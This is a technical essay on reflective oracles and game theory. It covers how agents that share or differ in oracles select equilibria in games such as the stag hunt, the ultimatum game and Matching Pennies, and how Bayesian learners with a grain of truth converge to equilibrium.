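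An agent could also apply the payoff rule to its own beliefs. The forum post *FixDT* describes a decision theory of the same name, in which an agent considers the beliefs that would be true if it held them and adopts those with the highest expected utility. The theory would settle the stag hunt if both hunters used it, but the proposer and the responder would each adopt the beliefs that suited them, and those beliefs would be inconsistent with each other.

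### Tossing a coin between oracles

When players prefer different equilibria, they might agree to a lottery. Using a public coin to choose between the two pure stag-hunt oracles produces a correlated equilibrium and gives each hunter 7/8 on average. The hunters would do better by always using the stag oracle, which gives them 1. But a coin works very well for A and B, who win only if they choose differently. Only A outputs 1 on heads and only B does on tails, so they always win and are treated alike, which no single reflective oracle can achieve.

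*Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) traces the general concept to Robert Aumann's 1974 work and describes it as a plan carried out by a mediator, who draws a joint action at random and tells each player only its own part. Because the recommendations are private, the mediator can achieve outcomes that no public coin can. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to be told to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives an expected 4 and disobeying 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows the other will be told to swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying 6. Both therefore obey, and they average 5 each, or 10 together.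 No Nash equilibrium gives them more than 28/3 together, so using a public coin to choose between Nash equilibria can't either.

The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses the oracle as the mediator. Every machine consults the same deterministic oracle, drawn from a probability distribution. Machines ask it which of several options has the highest expected value, and the distribution is reflective if every answer the oracle can give is correct *given that it gave that answer*. A driver reasons the same way after hearing a recommendation. For agents that maximise expected utility, the reflective distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria of their game.

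Unlike reflective oracles, these distributions form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also reflective. This makes them much easier to work with. In a finite game, for example, we can use linear programming to find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But the definition covers only finite sets of machines that always halt, and it doesn't let a machine's query depend on the answer to that same query. It therefore excludes the liar machine and M = O(M, 1/2).

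Using a lottery still requires a choice, because someone has to set the odds. In the stag hunt, a coin that picks the stag oracle with probability w gives each hunter 3/4 + w/4, and every w from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. The choice among three oracles has become a choice among a continuum of lotteries. The players also need to see the same draw and trust it. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* points out that a correlated equilibrium depends on a central and impartial source for its signal.

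### Conditional oracles

A more radical change is to ask the oracle a different question. The agents so far follow causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory instead ranks each action by the expected utility given that the agent takes it, so it counts what the action reveals about other agents. This expected utility is undefined for actions that have probability zero. For example, suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. If an ordinary reflective oracle assigns a low value to taking the $10, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would.

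*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from the observation that this trap is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the $10 with any positive probability, it sees that $10 is better. A conditional oracle takes four machines and reports which is greater: the probability that the first outputs 1 given that the second does, or the probability that the third outputs 1 given that the fourth does. As with the correlated version, nature draws the oracle from a distribution. The distribution is reflective only if the answers make sense as limits of cases in which every possible oracle has positive probability. Kakutani's theorem again proves that a reflective distribution exists for a finite set of machines, and under any such distribution the agent takes the $10.

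The post left open what several such agents would do together. When every outcome has positive probability, they play a fully mixed conditional equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint actions in which each player expects the same utility given any of its own actions. Their actions may be correlated because they all consult the same drawn oracle.

In one such equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2q − p and 2p − q, both players cooperate with probability 85.5%, both defect with probability 5.5%, and each player is the lone defector with probability 4.5%. A player who cooperates expects a payoff of (0.855 − 0.045)/0.9 = 0.9, and a player who defects expects 2 × 0.045/0.1 = 0.9. More generally, for every d between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium of this kind in which each player defects with probability d and expects a payoff of 1 − d. Full cooperation and full defection,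 the limits as d approaches 0 and 1, are also possible.

Conditional oracles therefore allow cooperation where ordinary ones do not, because the agents treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. But they also allow a continuum of outcomes in this game, where ordinary oracles allow only one, and their definition does not favour the better outcomes. In the stag hunt, too, the conditional equilibria include a family that gives each hunter a payoff of 3/4, as well as the one in which both always hunt the stag.

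### Agreeing on the principle

An objection to all these rules is that the agents have to agree on which one to use. If one hunter uses the payoff-dominant oracle and the other the risk-dominant one, the first hunts the stag alone and gets nothing. Choosing between the two rules is therefore itself a stag hunt, with the same payoffs. The hunters would also have to agree on any further rule for choosing between rules.

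One attempt to avoid the regress is to let the players find a good outcome themselves. The procedure in *Distributed Cooperation* divides the space of strategies into small cells, and each player ranks the cells, mainly by its own utility. In each round, the players adjust their strategies to exclude the cells they like least, and a random draw assigns each player some already excluded cells to keep excluding. The procedure ends with a single cell, which is Pareto optimal if we judge every cell by its midpoint. A commenter found that this can still miss large gains. The procedure can choose a cell whose midpoint is worth (2, 2, 3) to three players over one whose midpoint is worth (100, 100, 2.9999999), even if a point worth (100, 100, 3) lies right beside the second midpoint. The author accepted the flaw and proposed aiming only for outcomes that no alternative improves on by more than a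 small amount for every player. The players must still agree in advance to follow this procedure and accept the same random draws.

The best reply to the objection is that a principle greatly reduces what the agents must agree on. Instead of sharing an infinite table with a separate entry for every game, they need only share a short rule, or even just the equilibria it selects in the games they actually play. Payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium in many games, so people who disagree about the theory may never notice. Also, if a program can compute the equilibrium the rule selects in every finite game, we can add those choices to the tests in the search of Leike and colleagues, and the search will converge on a reflective oracle that makes them.

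People could also plausibly learn a short rule from each other. Wyeth and colleagues suggested a common culture as one setting in which agents might share an oracle, and it is much easier to teach people "hunt the stag if you both gain by it" than to settle every game separately. The regress then ends with a fact about the agents' history, that they had the same teachers, rather than with a further principle. A shared principle works best where the agents' interests coincide. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can always recommend a principle that gives it $9, and the responder can recommend equal shares, so they may need to bargain over the principle just as they would have bargained over the money.

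## Letting agents learn their way to an equilibrium

Two hunters who can't agree on a principle might still learn to coordinate if they hunt together every day. Each can start with a guess about how the other behaves and revise it after seeing what the other does. On this view, nobody has to choose an equilibrium in advance, because the players reach one through experience.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

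The classic result of this kind comes from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). The same players repeat one game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions after each round, and has a prior over its opponents' strategies. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. Each player treats its opponents' strategies as independent, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected total payoff, giving later rounds less weight. It doesn't have to know the others' payoffs or assume that they are rational.

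One more condition is absolute continuity, which requires that any event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the players to have a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually play.

Under these conditions, the players' forecasts of future play eventually become accurate. Each player chooses a best reply to their forecast, so play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a time after which play is within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

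Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with "grim trigger" strategies. A player using one cooperates until some chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. One version never defects first. If a player believes its opponent is using one of these strategies, its best reply is also one of them, so two players with such beliefs easily have a grain of truth.

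The equilibrium they reach depends on their priors. In the earlier game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and each player assigns probability h to its opponent never defecting first and 1 − h to its opponent defecting from the start. Cooperating until the opponent defects has an expected value of 10h − (1 − h), and defecting from the start has an expected value of 2h, so a player cooperates if h is above 1/9. Two players with h = 1/5 cooperate forever and two with h = 1/20 defect forever, though both pairs have a grain of truth and end up in equilibrium.

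Adding just tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, can spoil the example. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a player who thinks its opponent probably always defects but may be playing tit for tat. The player's best reply may be to defect until the opponent cooperates and then play tit for tat, but this strategy is not in the class. We could add it too, but then beliefs about the larger class might have best replies outside it.

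### A class that contains its own best replies

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs about the class itself. A very small class can do this. If it contains only each player's strategy from some Nash equilibrium, it includes the best replies, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member. The computable strategies are countable, but a player who considers all of them needs more computational power than any of them has. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

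Their solution is to give the players and the strategies they consider the same reflective oracle O. A strategy is then a machine that reads the history, may consult O, and outputs an action. Some machines never halt after some histories, but the oracle's completion still gives them action probabilities. Every machine therefore represents a strategy, so we can list all the strategies by listing the machines, without knowing which ones halt. The class includes every computable strategy.

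A player also needs a forecast that gives some weight to every one of these strategies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a dominant mixture ζ, which means that for every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who forecasts with ζ therefore never rules out anything an opponent in the class might do, and learns to predict any such opponent.

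If the prior weights w(π) are computable to any precision and add up to 1, the weighted average of the strategies is itself in the class, with c = w(π). The usual weights in this field favour short programs, but they add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. This makes forecasting harder. To forecast the next action, we divide the total weighted probability of the history plus that action by the total for the history alone. If the estimate of the denominator may still rise, the ratio may still fall, so a machine can't safely commit to an action based on its current estimate.

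Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine Q that refers to itself. Let x be the actions the forecast player has taken so far, and let N(x) be the sum of w(π)π(x) over all strategies π, where π(x) is the probability of those actions given what the player observed. Q works as follows:

1. It obtains its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It uses the oracle to estimate D(x), the probability that Q's own completed strategy gives to x. The queries are about Q's behaviour after shorter histories, and Q finds the answers by binary search without running itself.
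3. For each possible next action a, it approximates N(xa)/D(x) from below.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and assigns each action a growing share of that interval as the estimates rise. It outputs the action whose share contains the number. If no share ever contains it, Q runs forever.

The mixture ζ is the completion of Q. Completing a machine can only add to the probability of an action, so ζ gives action a a probability of at least N(xa)/D(x) after x. Since D(x) is the probability that ζ gives to x, multiplying by it gives

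ζ(xa) ≥ N(xa) ≥ w(π)π(xa),

which is the dominance we wanted. The same inequality one round earlier shows that the shares in step 4 fit into the interval, because they add up to N(x)/D(x), which is at most 1.

A player who forecasts its opponents with ζ can estimate the value of each action to any precision by looking finitely many rounds ahead. The error is at most the discounted value of all later rounds. The player still can't confirm that two actions are exactly equal in value, so it chooses between them with one oracle call, as the agents did in one-shot games. The resulting strategy is a machine with access to O, so it is in the class. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best reply also always exists, but that typically no machine with the oracle can compute it.

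So ζ gives positive weight to best replies to ζ, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs, players who use ζ to predict each other and play best replies will eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care very little about future rounds will eventually choose heads about half the time, although the definition of a best reply doesn't require them to randomise.

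Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that this followed immediately from their solution. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, say that the earlier paper neither constructed the class of strategies explicitly nor gave a proof. They also correct its claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Players must know the game and have suitable priors, but they don't need to know how their opponents reason. According to the forum post announcing it, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, the later work had not yet appeared in a journal.

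### Players who do not know the game

The main result of 2016 is about a harder problem, in which the players don't know the game or even that other players exist. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and has a prior over all the environments that a machine with the oracle can produce. The real environment, including the other players, is one of these.

Bayesian players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in Matching Pennies. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Each could win every round by changing its strategy, but each has a prior that gives a very high probability to never receiving a reward again if it does. Neither ever deviates, so neither learns that this belief is wrong.

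Thompson sampling makes players experiment. A Thompson sampler draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if that environment were real until only a small fraction of the discounted value remaining at the time of the draw is left. It then draws again, and the fraction shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Eventually, the fearful mismatcher draws an environment in which playing tails is safe, and plays tails.

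By an earlier theorem, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the best achievable value and the player's own tends to zero. The gap is never negative, so its expected value is at least ε times the probability that it is ε or more. Since the expected gap tends to zero, this probability does too. Each player's probability of making an ε-best reply therefore tends to 1.

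For this to work with several Thompson samplers, each must be part of an environment that the others consider possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a Thompson sampler can run on a machine with the oracle, provided its prior weights are computable to any precision with the oracle and add up to 1. If the weights add up to less than 1, the sampler might not draw an environment. The researchers use the limit-computable oracle to obtain limit-computable strategies that converge in this sense in every computable game, whether or not it repeats.

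Thompson samplers learn only about the situations they reach. Leike and colleagues contrast them with players who already know the game and each other's strategies. With a reflective oracle, such players reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which everyone would make a best reply after every history, including those that never occur. In a repeated ultimatum game, Thompson samplers may never learn what would happen after an offer that nobody makes, so their replies to it may be poor.

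Experimenting can also cause large losses. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* points out that Thompson sampling "necessarily sacrifices many horizons until convergence". The theorem doesn't count these losses, because it compares a player's strategy only with the best one available given the history so far. Against a grim trigger opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single experimental defection ends the opponent's cooperation forever. Defecting is then optimal, so a player who keeps defecting satisfies the theorem, but in a much worse equilibrium than the one it left.

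### Two impossibility theorems

Other theorists had proved that this kind of learning is impossible under conditions that look quite reasonable. One set of results is by John Nachbar, from 1997 and 2005. They cover repeated games such as Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and it helps to know the opponent's move. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

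- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as renaming its actions, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best reply in the class.

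Matching Pennies shows where the conflict comes from. If the class contains a deterministic matcher, by symmetry it also contains the mismatcher from the diagonal argument, which always plays the opposite of what the matcher plays. If the matcher has learned to predict this opponent, it can't be making best replies.

The class of strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can play lacks purity. Suppose all the machines are numbered, and consider a contrarian strategy for a game with two actions. In round t, it asks the oracle which action machine t would be more likely to take after the present history, then takes the other one. Any deterministic strategy in the class is machine t for some t, so in round t it takes an action that the contrarian never takes. No deterministic strategy in the class can therefore replace the contrarian. The contrarian is also one of the numbered machines,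 and in the round with its own number it asks the oracle about itself, as the liar machine does, so it must take each action with probability 1/2.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives the other result. In some games where players are uncertain about their opponents' payoffs, rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. Trying to predict an opponent may lead a player to change its own behaviour. The opponent notices and changes its behaviour too, which makes the prediction wrong. Foster and Young write that predicted and actual probabilities in these games differ substantially "a positive fraction of the time".

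In the version that Wyeth and colleagues discuss, a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution changes each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomises only if its two actions have exactly the same expected value, which has probability zero after this change. So the players almost surely choose definite actions. If both predicted each other correctly, one of them would do better by switching, so at least one player must be predicting wrongly or not making a best reply.

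### How the oracle keeps players indifferent

Wyeth and colleagues first reply that their theorem covers only computable payoffs, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost surely not computable. This is correct but not very satisfying, because computable payoffs lie as close as we like to any others. We would still like to know how players with slightly altered computable payoffs manage to be exactly indifferent.

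The second reply is that the oracle can make players exactly indifferent. A player's forecast gives some weight to machines that may never halt, and the oracle sets the output probabilities for those that don't. Suppose a matcher who cares only about the current round gives weight 0.42 to machines that play heads, 0.48 to machines that play tails, and 0.10 to machines that run forever. If the oracle assigns 0.08 of that 0.10 to heads, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the matcher is indifferent. If matching on heads paid 1.02 instead of 1, the matcher would be indifferent when the probability of heads was about 0.495, so an oracle that assigned about 0.075 to heads would restore the tie.

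This shows that completions can make two actions equal, but the definition also allows an oracle to complete those machines in many other ways. Yet Wyeth and colleagues' theorem for repeated games holds with every reflective oracle, so something must force the ties to occur.

It is the players' own strategies that force them, because each player's forecast gives weight to the other's actual strategy, and the oracle determines how that strategy breaks ties. Suppose the matcher gives weight 0.8 to the mismatcher's actual strategy and 0.2 to other strategies that together play heads 30% of the time. If the mismatcher really plays heads with probability t, the matcher's forecast of heads is

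0.06 + 0.8t.

Suppose the mismatcher also gives weight 0.8 to the matcher's actual strategy, and 0.2 to other strategies that play heads 60% of the time. If the matcher plays heads with probability s, the mismatcher's forecast is 0.12 + 0.8s. As with the liar machine, the two strategies are consistent only if both players are indifferent, which gives t = 0.55 and s = 0.475. As the players' forecasts of each other improve, these probabilities approach 1/2.

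If the matcher's payoff for matching on heads is 1.02, t falls from 0.55 to about 0.544 and the matcher is indifferent again. The mismatcher makes this adjustment without knowing the matcher's payoffs. Its program only compares its own two actions and, when they tie, follows the oracle's answer. That answer has the right probability because the oracle's table has to be consistent with the matcher's program, which includes the matcher's payoffs.

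I think this is the main limit on what learning explains here. The players in Foster and Young's theorem can learn only from each other's observed actions. Players with a reflective oracle also use a table that depends on everyone's payoffs, including payoffs they have never observed. Learning makes their forecasts accurate, but the oracle supplies the exact probabilities that stop accurate forecasters from exploiting each other.

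### What learning leaves open

Learning removes some of the earlier assumptions. Hunters who start with ζ don't need to know each other's programs or encode the game in the same way. If they miscoordinate, they see it and revise their forecasts. They don't even need the same prior weights, as long as each hunter's forecast dominates the class.

But repetition also adds equilibria. Hunting the stag every day is an equilibrium of the repeated stag hunt, and so is catching hares every day. Alternating between the two is another, because neither hunter can gain by breaking the pattern on any day. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that play will approach some equilibrium of the repeated game.

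Which one it approaches depends partly on the players' priors, as the Prisoner's Dilemma example showed, and partly on the oracle. Suppose two hunters care only about today's payoff, so each hunts the stag if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 3/4. Each gives weight 0.70 to strategies that start with the stag whatever the oracle, 0.20 to strategies that start with a hare, and 0.10 to its partner's actual strategy. If the partner hunts the stag with probability s, the forecast is 0.70 + 0.10s. There are three consistent solutions:

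| s | Forecast that the partner hunts the stag | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | hare |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | either |
| 1 | 0.80 | stag |

These are the three kinds of solution we found in the one-shot game, and which one occurs still depends on the oracle. With a stronger prior, the result would be the same under every reflective oracle: both hunters would go after the stag if the first group of strategies had a weight above 0.75, and both would catch hares if it had a weight below 0.65. So in this example the prior determines the equilibrium unless it leaves the hunters close to indifferent, when the equilibrium depends on the oracle. An oracle can also assign either output to machines that never halt, so giving weight to such machines widens the range in which the oracle matters.

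A prior that favours short programs, like a shared principle, is easier to agree on than a separate choice for every game. But agents must then do some of the coordinating before they start learning. Sandroni and Werlang (1995) make a similar point in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, where they call absolute continuity a coordination assumption. They consider it harmless in a game with finitely many rounds, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game it requires more, because it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

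Absolute continuity isn't always necessary for learning. Someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias assigns probability zero to its exact value, but still learns to predict the tosses well. Some other methods, such as no-regret learning, don't use a prior over strategies. But the theorems of 2016 and 2025 rely on the grain of truth, and therefore on the shared oracle. An opponent with a different oracle might use a strategy outside the class, and then the proofs wouldn't apply.

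### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that learn to predict their own actions as well as their observations. A Bayesian player normally predicts the rest of the world and treats its own strategy as separate. An embedded agent has a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent, so it can treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

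The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones, so the prior favours universes in which other agents resemble the one making the prediction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both can rationally cooperate.

This kind of reasoning can also help select an equilibrium. Suppose a stag hunter expects its partner to make the same choice with probability r, and otherwise to hunt the stag half the time. Hunting the stag is then worth r + (1 − r)/2, which is more than the 3/4 from a hare when r is above 1/2. A hunter who ignored the similarity and expected the partner to hunt the stag half the time would hunt hares. Similarity doesn't help A and B, who win only by choosing differently, because it gives neither of them a reason to prefer one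 action and makes them more likely to choose the same one.

If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is within ε of the best reply to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. These beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Two hunters might catch hares forever because each wrongly expects to hunt alone if it goes after the stag. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities, but its convergence result is for the subjective kind. The paper still relies on a shared oracle to give its most general agents a grain of truth.

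## What happens when agents use different oracles

The proofs about learning and the theorem about one-shot games assume that every player uses the same oracle. If players use different oracles, the outcome depends on which machines each oracle covers. The oracles may be separate, each reflective only about machines that use it, or they may form a family in which each oracle answers correctly about machines that use any oracle in the family. Or the players may have to learn about each other, each with a prior over the strategies that its own oracle makes computable.

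### Two stag hunters with separate oracles

The definition by Fallenstein and colleagues compares an oracle's answers only with what machines do when they run with that same oracle. Suppose the first stag hunter uses a reflective oracle O₁ and the second uses a different one, O₂. When the first hunter's machine E₁ runs the partner's program, it sends every oracle question in that program to O₁, although the real partner consults O₂.

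Suppose O₁ selects the stag for both hunters and O₂ selects hares for both. The first hunter, using O₁, goes after the stag expecting a payoff of 1 and gets nothing. The second, using O₂, catches a hare and gets the 3/4 it expected. But it wrongly predicted that its partner would catch a hare too, and it would have earned 1 by hunting the stag. Each hunter's choice was a best reply to its forecast but not to what the other hunter did.

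The equilibrium theorem still applies to each oracle separately. If O₁ gives the equilibrium (s₁, s₂) and O₂ gives (t₁, t₂), the agents actually play (s₁, t₂), which is half of one equilibrium and half of the other. The stag hunt has three equilibria, so two hunters can disagree in three ways, apart from swapping roles:

| Probability of hunting the stag (hunter 1, hunter 2) | Hunter 1 expects | Hunter 1 gets | Hunter 2 expects | Hunter 2 gets |
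|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1, 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| 3/4, 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

None of these is an equilibrium, though in the middle row the second hunter does better than it expected.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer and the responder prefer different oracles. If each uses its favourite, the proposer offers $1, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. If each uses the other's favourite, the proposer splits the $10 evenly with a responder who would have accepted $1.

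A hunter that suspects its partner has a different oracle can model the partner as one of two simple programs, one that always hunts the stag and one that always catches hares. If it thinks the two are equally likely, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 1/2 and catching a hare has 3/4, so it catches a hare whatever its own oracle would have selected. Catching a hare is the risk-dominant action, which in a symmetric two-player, two-action game is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Doubt about the partner's oracle therefore restores the case for risk dominance.

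### When the disagreement is harmless

Different oracles can't cause problems in a game with only one equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies, because both must select it. They also can't cause problems if they differ only about other games.

Two-player zero-sum games are safe even when they have several equilibria. Let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to make as small as possible, and let (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂) be equilibria. Then

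u(s₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, t₂).

The first inequality holds because the first player can't gain by leaving the first equilibrium, and the other holds because the second player can't gain by leaving the second. Swapping the two equilibria gives

u(t₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, s₂).

So all four payoffs equal the same number v. The first player can't earn more than v against t₂, because t₁ is a best reply to t₂ and earns v. The second player can't push the first player's payoff below v against s₁, because s₂ is a best reply to s₁ and leaves it at v. Therefore (s₁, t₂) is an equilibrium too. Nash called this property interchangeability in 1951, and called games that have it solvable.

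For example, suppose each player in Matching Pennies can use either a penny or a nickel, and only heads or tails affects who wins. One oracle may make both players use pennies, and another may make both use nickels. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, both wrongly predict the other's coin, but each still shows heads half the time and wins half the time.

The argument works only for two players. Adding a third player who makes no choices and pays the hunters whatever they win turns the stag hunt into a three-player zero-sum game, but the hunters can still fail to coordinate in the same way.

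### What agents with separate oracles never do

Even when play is not an equilibrium, the agents avoid some mistakes. An action is strictly dominated if another action, or a mixture of actions, earns more whatever the other players do. Iterated elimination removes all such actions, then removes any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational players who commonly believe that everyone is rational choose only actions that survive this process, but they need not play a Nash equilibrium.

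Agents with separate oracles also choose only actions that survive every round of elimination. Any action an agent might take belongs to the equilibrium that its own oracle selects. Each action in that equilibrium is a best reply to the other agents' actions in it, so the first round removes none of them. Since they all remain, the same argument applies to every later round.

An example from the same encyclopedia shows what this guarantees. Ann chooses a column and Bob a row, and each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's:

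| | Ann plays x | Ann plays y | Ann plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob plays l** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Bob plays c** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Bob plays r** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always does better with l than with r, so we can eliminate r. Ann's only reason to choose z was that Bob might choose r, so we can then eliminate z. If Ann's oracle selects (x, l) and Bob's selects (y, c), they play x and c and get 1 each instead of 3. But whichever oracles they use, they never reach the cells where one of them gets nothing.

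Bernheim and Pearce independently proposed a closely related idea, rationalizability, in 1984. An action is rationalizable if some chain of beliefs supports it, in which every player responds as well as possible to what it expects the others to do. With two players, the rationalizable actions are the ones that survive elimination. With three or more, elimination can also leave actions that make sense only if a player expects the others' choices to be correlated. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Charles can bet on either of Ann's two moves to win 3, or bet that Ann's and Bob's moves will match to win 2. If he thinks the moves always match and Ann is equally likely to make either, he expects to win 2 by betting on a match and 1.5 on average from either other bet. If he thinks the moves are independent, betting on Ann's more likely move is always better than betting on a match. Separate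 calls to the oracle are independent, as with Matt's bet on the pennies, so an agent in Charles's place never bets on a match.

The agents also avoid some actions that are rationalizable. Suppose the two friends who might play Matching Pennies each get 3 for staying at home. A player who goes out alone gets 1. If both go out, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets nothing. The matcher could justify playing heads by expecting the mismatcher to play heads. The mismatcher would play heads if they expected tails from the matcher, the matcher would play tails if they expected tails from the mismatcher, and the mismatcher would play tails if they expected heads from the matcher. Each action in this chain is a best reply to the action the player expects, and the chain can repeat forever.

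But no reflective oracle supports it. Within one oracle, the same query determines both what the matcher chooses and what the mismatcher expects it to choose, so the two can't differ. In this game, coming out is worthwhile only if the other player makes the losing move with probability at least 2/3. The matcher would therefore play heads only if the mismatcher played heads at least 2/3 of the time. The mismatcher would play heads only if the matcher played tails at least 2/3 of the time, and the matcher would play tails only if the mismatcher played tails at least 2/3 of the time. The mismatcher can't play both heads and tails that often, and the same conflict arises if we start with the matcher playing tails, so the only equilibrium is for both to stay at home. Both agents therefore stay at home even if they use different reflective oracles, though common belief in rationality would allow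 them to come out.

### Oracles that answer questions about each other

The hunters made mistakes because their oracles cover too few machines. Suppose instead that O₁ and O₂ both answer correctly about every machine that uses either of them, and that a program specifies which oracle answers each question.

The fixed-point proof also covers this case if it starts from a proposed table for each oracle and a single function eval that gives each machine's probability of outputting 1. The same rules for revising an answer apply to both tables, though at a tie the tables may contain different probabilities. When a machine queries O₂, the revision of eval uses the second table. The space of proposals is still a product of intervals, the permitted revisions still form a convex set, and the argument about limits is unchanged, so a fixed point exists. The same proof works for any number of oracles.

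Such a family is one oracle with labelled parts, since we can write O₁(M, p) and O₂(M, p) as O(1, M, p) and O(2, M, p). An ordinary reflective oracle already contains families like this. We can make two copies of each program, labelled 1 and 2 in a comment, and define Oᵢ's answer about the program as the oracle's answer about copy i. We also have to redirect each call inside the program in the same way. The copies behave identically, so all the answers are correct.

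For machines that always halt, the oracles in a family can disagree only at ties. This rules out the mismatch in the stag hunt. E₁ now runs the real partner with O₂, so the first oracle can select the stag only if that partner hunts it with probability at least 3/4, and the same constraint applies to the second oracle. The hunters therefore have the same three equilibria as when they shared an oracle. Neither oracle selects an equilibrium on its own, because its answers must be consistent with the other's.

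In the mixed equilibrium, the query (E₁, 1/2) is a tie, so O₂ may answer 1 with any probability, even though O₁ does so with probability 3/4. The second hunter therefore can't predict its partner by putting the partner's query to O₂. It has to ask O₂ about the machine that puts the query to O₁, and a binary search then gives the correct probability of 3/4.

Wyeth and colleagues use a similar construction when players have different sets of actions, as when a proposer chooses between an even split and a low offer and a responder chooses between accepting and refusing. Their typed oracle requires the cutoffs for each player's actions to add up to 1 separately. The action named in a query shows which set it concerns, and the oracle treats an output of the wrong type as a failure to halt. Without types, an oracle for the merged sets could complete a proposer's machine by assigning some probability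 to "refuse". Giving each set its own reflective oracle doesn't work either, because those oracles would have to answer queries about each other. The labels here mark types of output instead of owners, but the proof again works because the larger space of proposals is still convex and compact.

In an intermediate case, O₂ covers both kinds of machine, while O₁ covers only its own. We can construct O₂ by holding O₁'s table fixed and applying the fixed-point argument to the rest. The second hunter then correctly predicts what the first will do, while the first still models its partner as using O₁. The second hunter matches the first, so both hunt whichever O₁ selects, stag or hares.

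The player with the narrower oracle therefore gets its way. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who can't see that the responder's oracle differs may offer $1, and a responder who foresees the offer accepts it. If the responder has the narrower oracle instead, and that oracle makes it refuse low offers, it gets the even split. This holds only if the better-informed player has a single best reply. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, the first hunter goes after the stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the second indifferent. O₂ may then make the second hunter always catch hares, which reduces the first hunter's payoff from 3/4 to 3/16.

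### Learning about an opponent with another oracle

Players who start with broad priors can recover from wrong forecasts. Suppose the second hunter catches hares every day. The strategy "always catch hares" is computable, so machines can play it with any reflective oracle, including O₁. The first hunter gives it positive weight, learns to expect hares, and stops hunting the stag alone. This works even if the second hunter's full strategy is uncomputable, as long as its actions match those of a computable strategy after the histories that actually occur. Kalai and Lehrer's condition concerns the probabilities of actual play.

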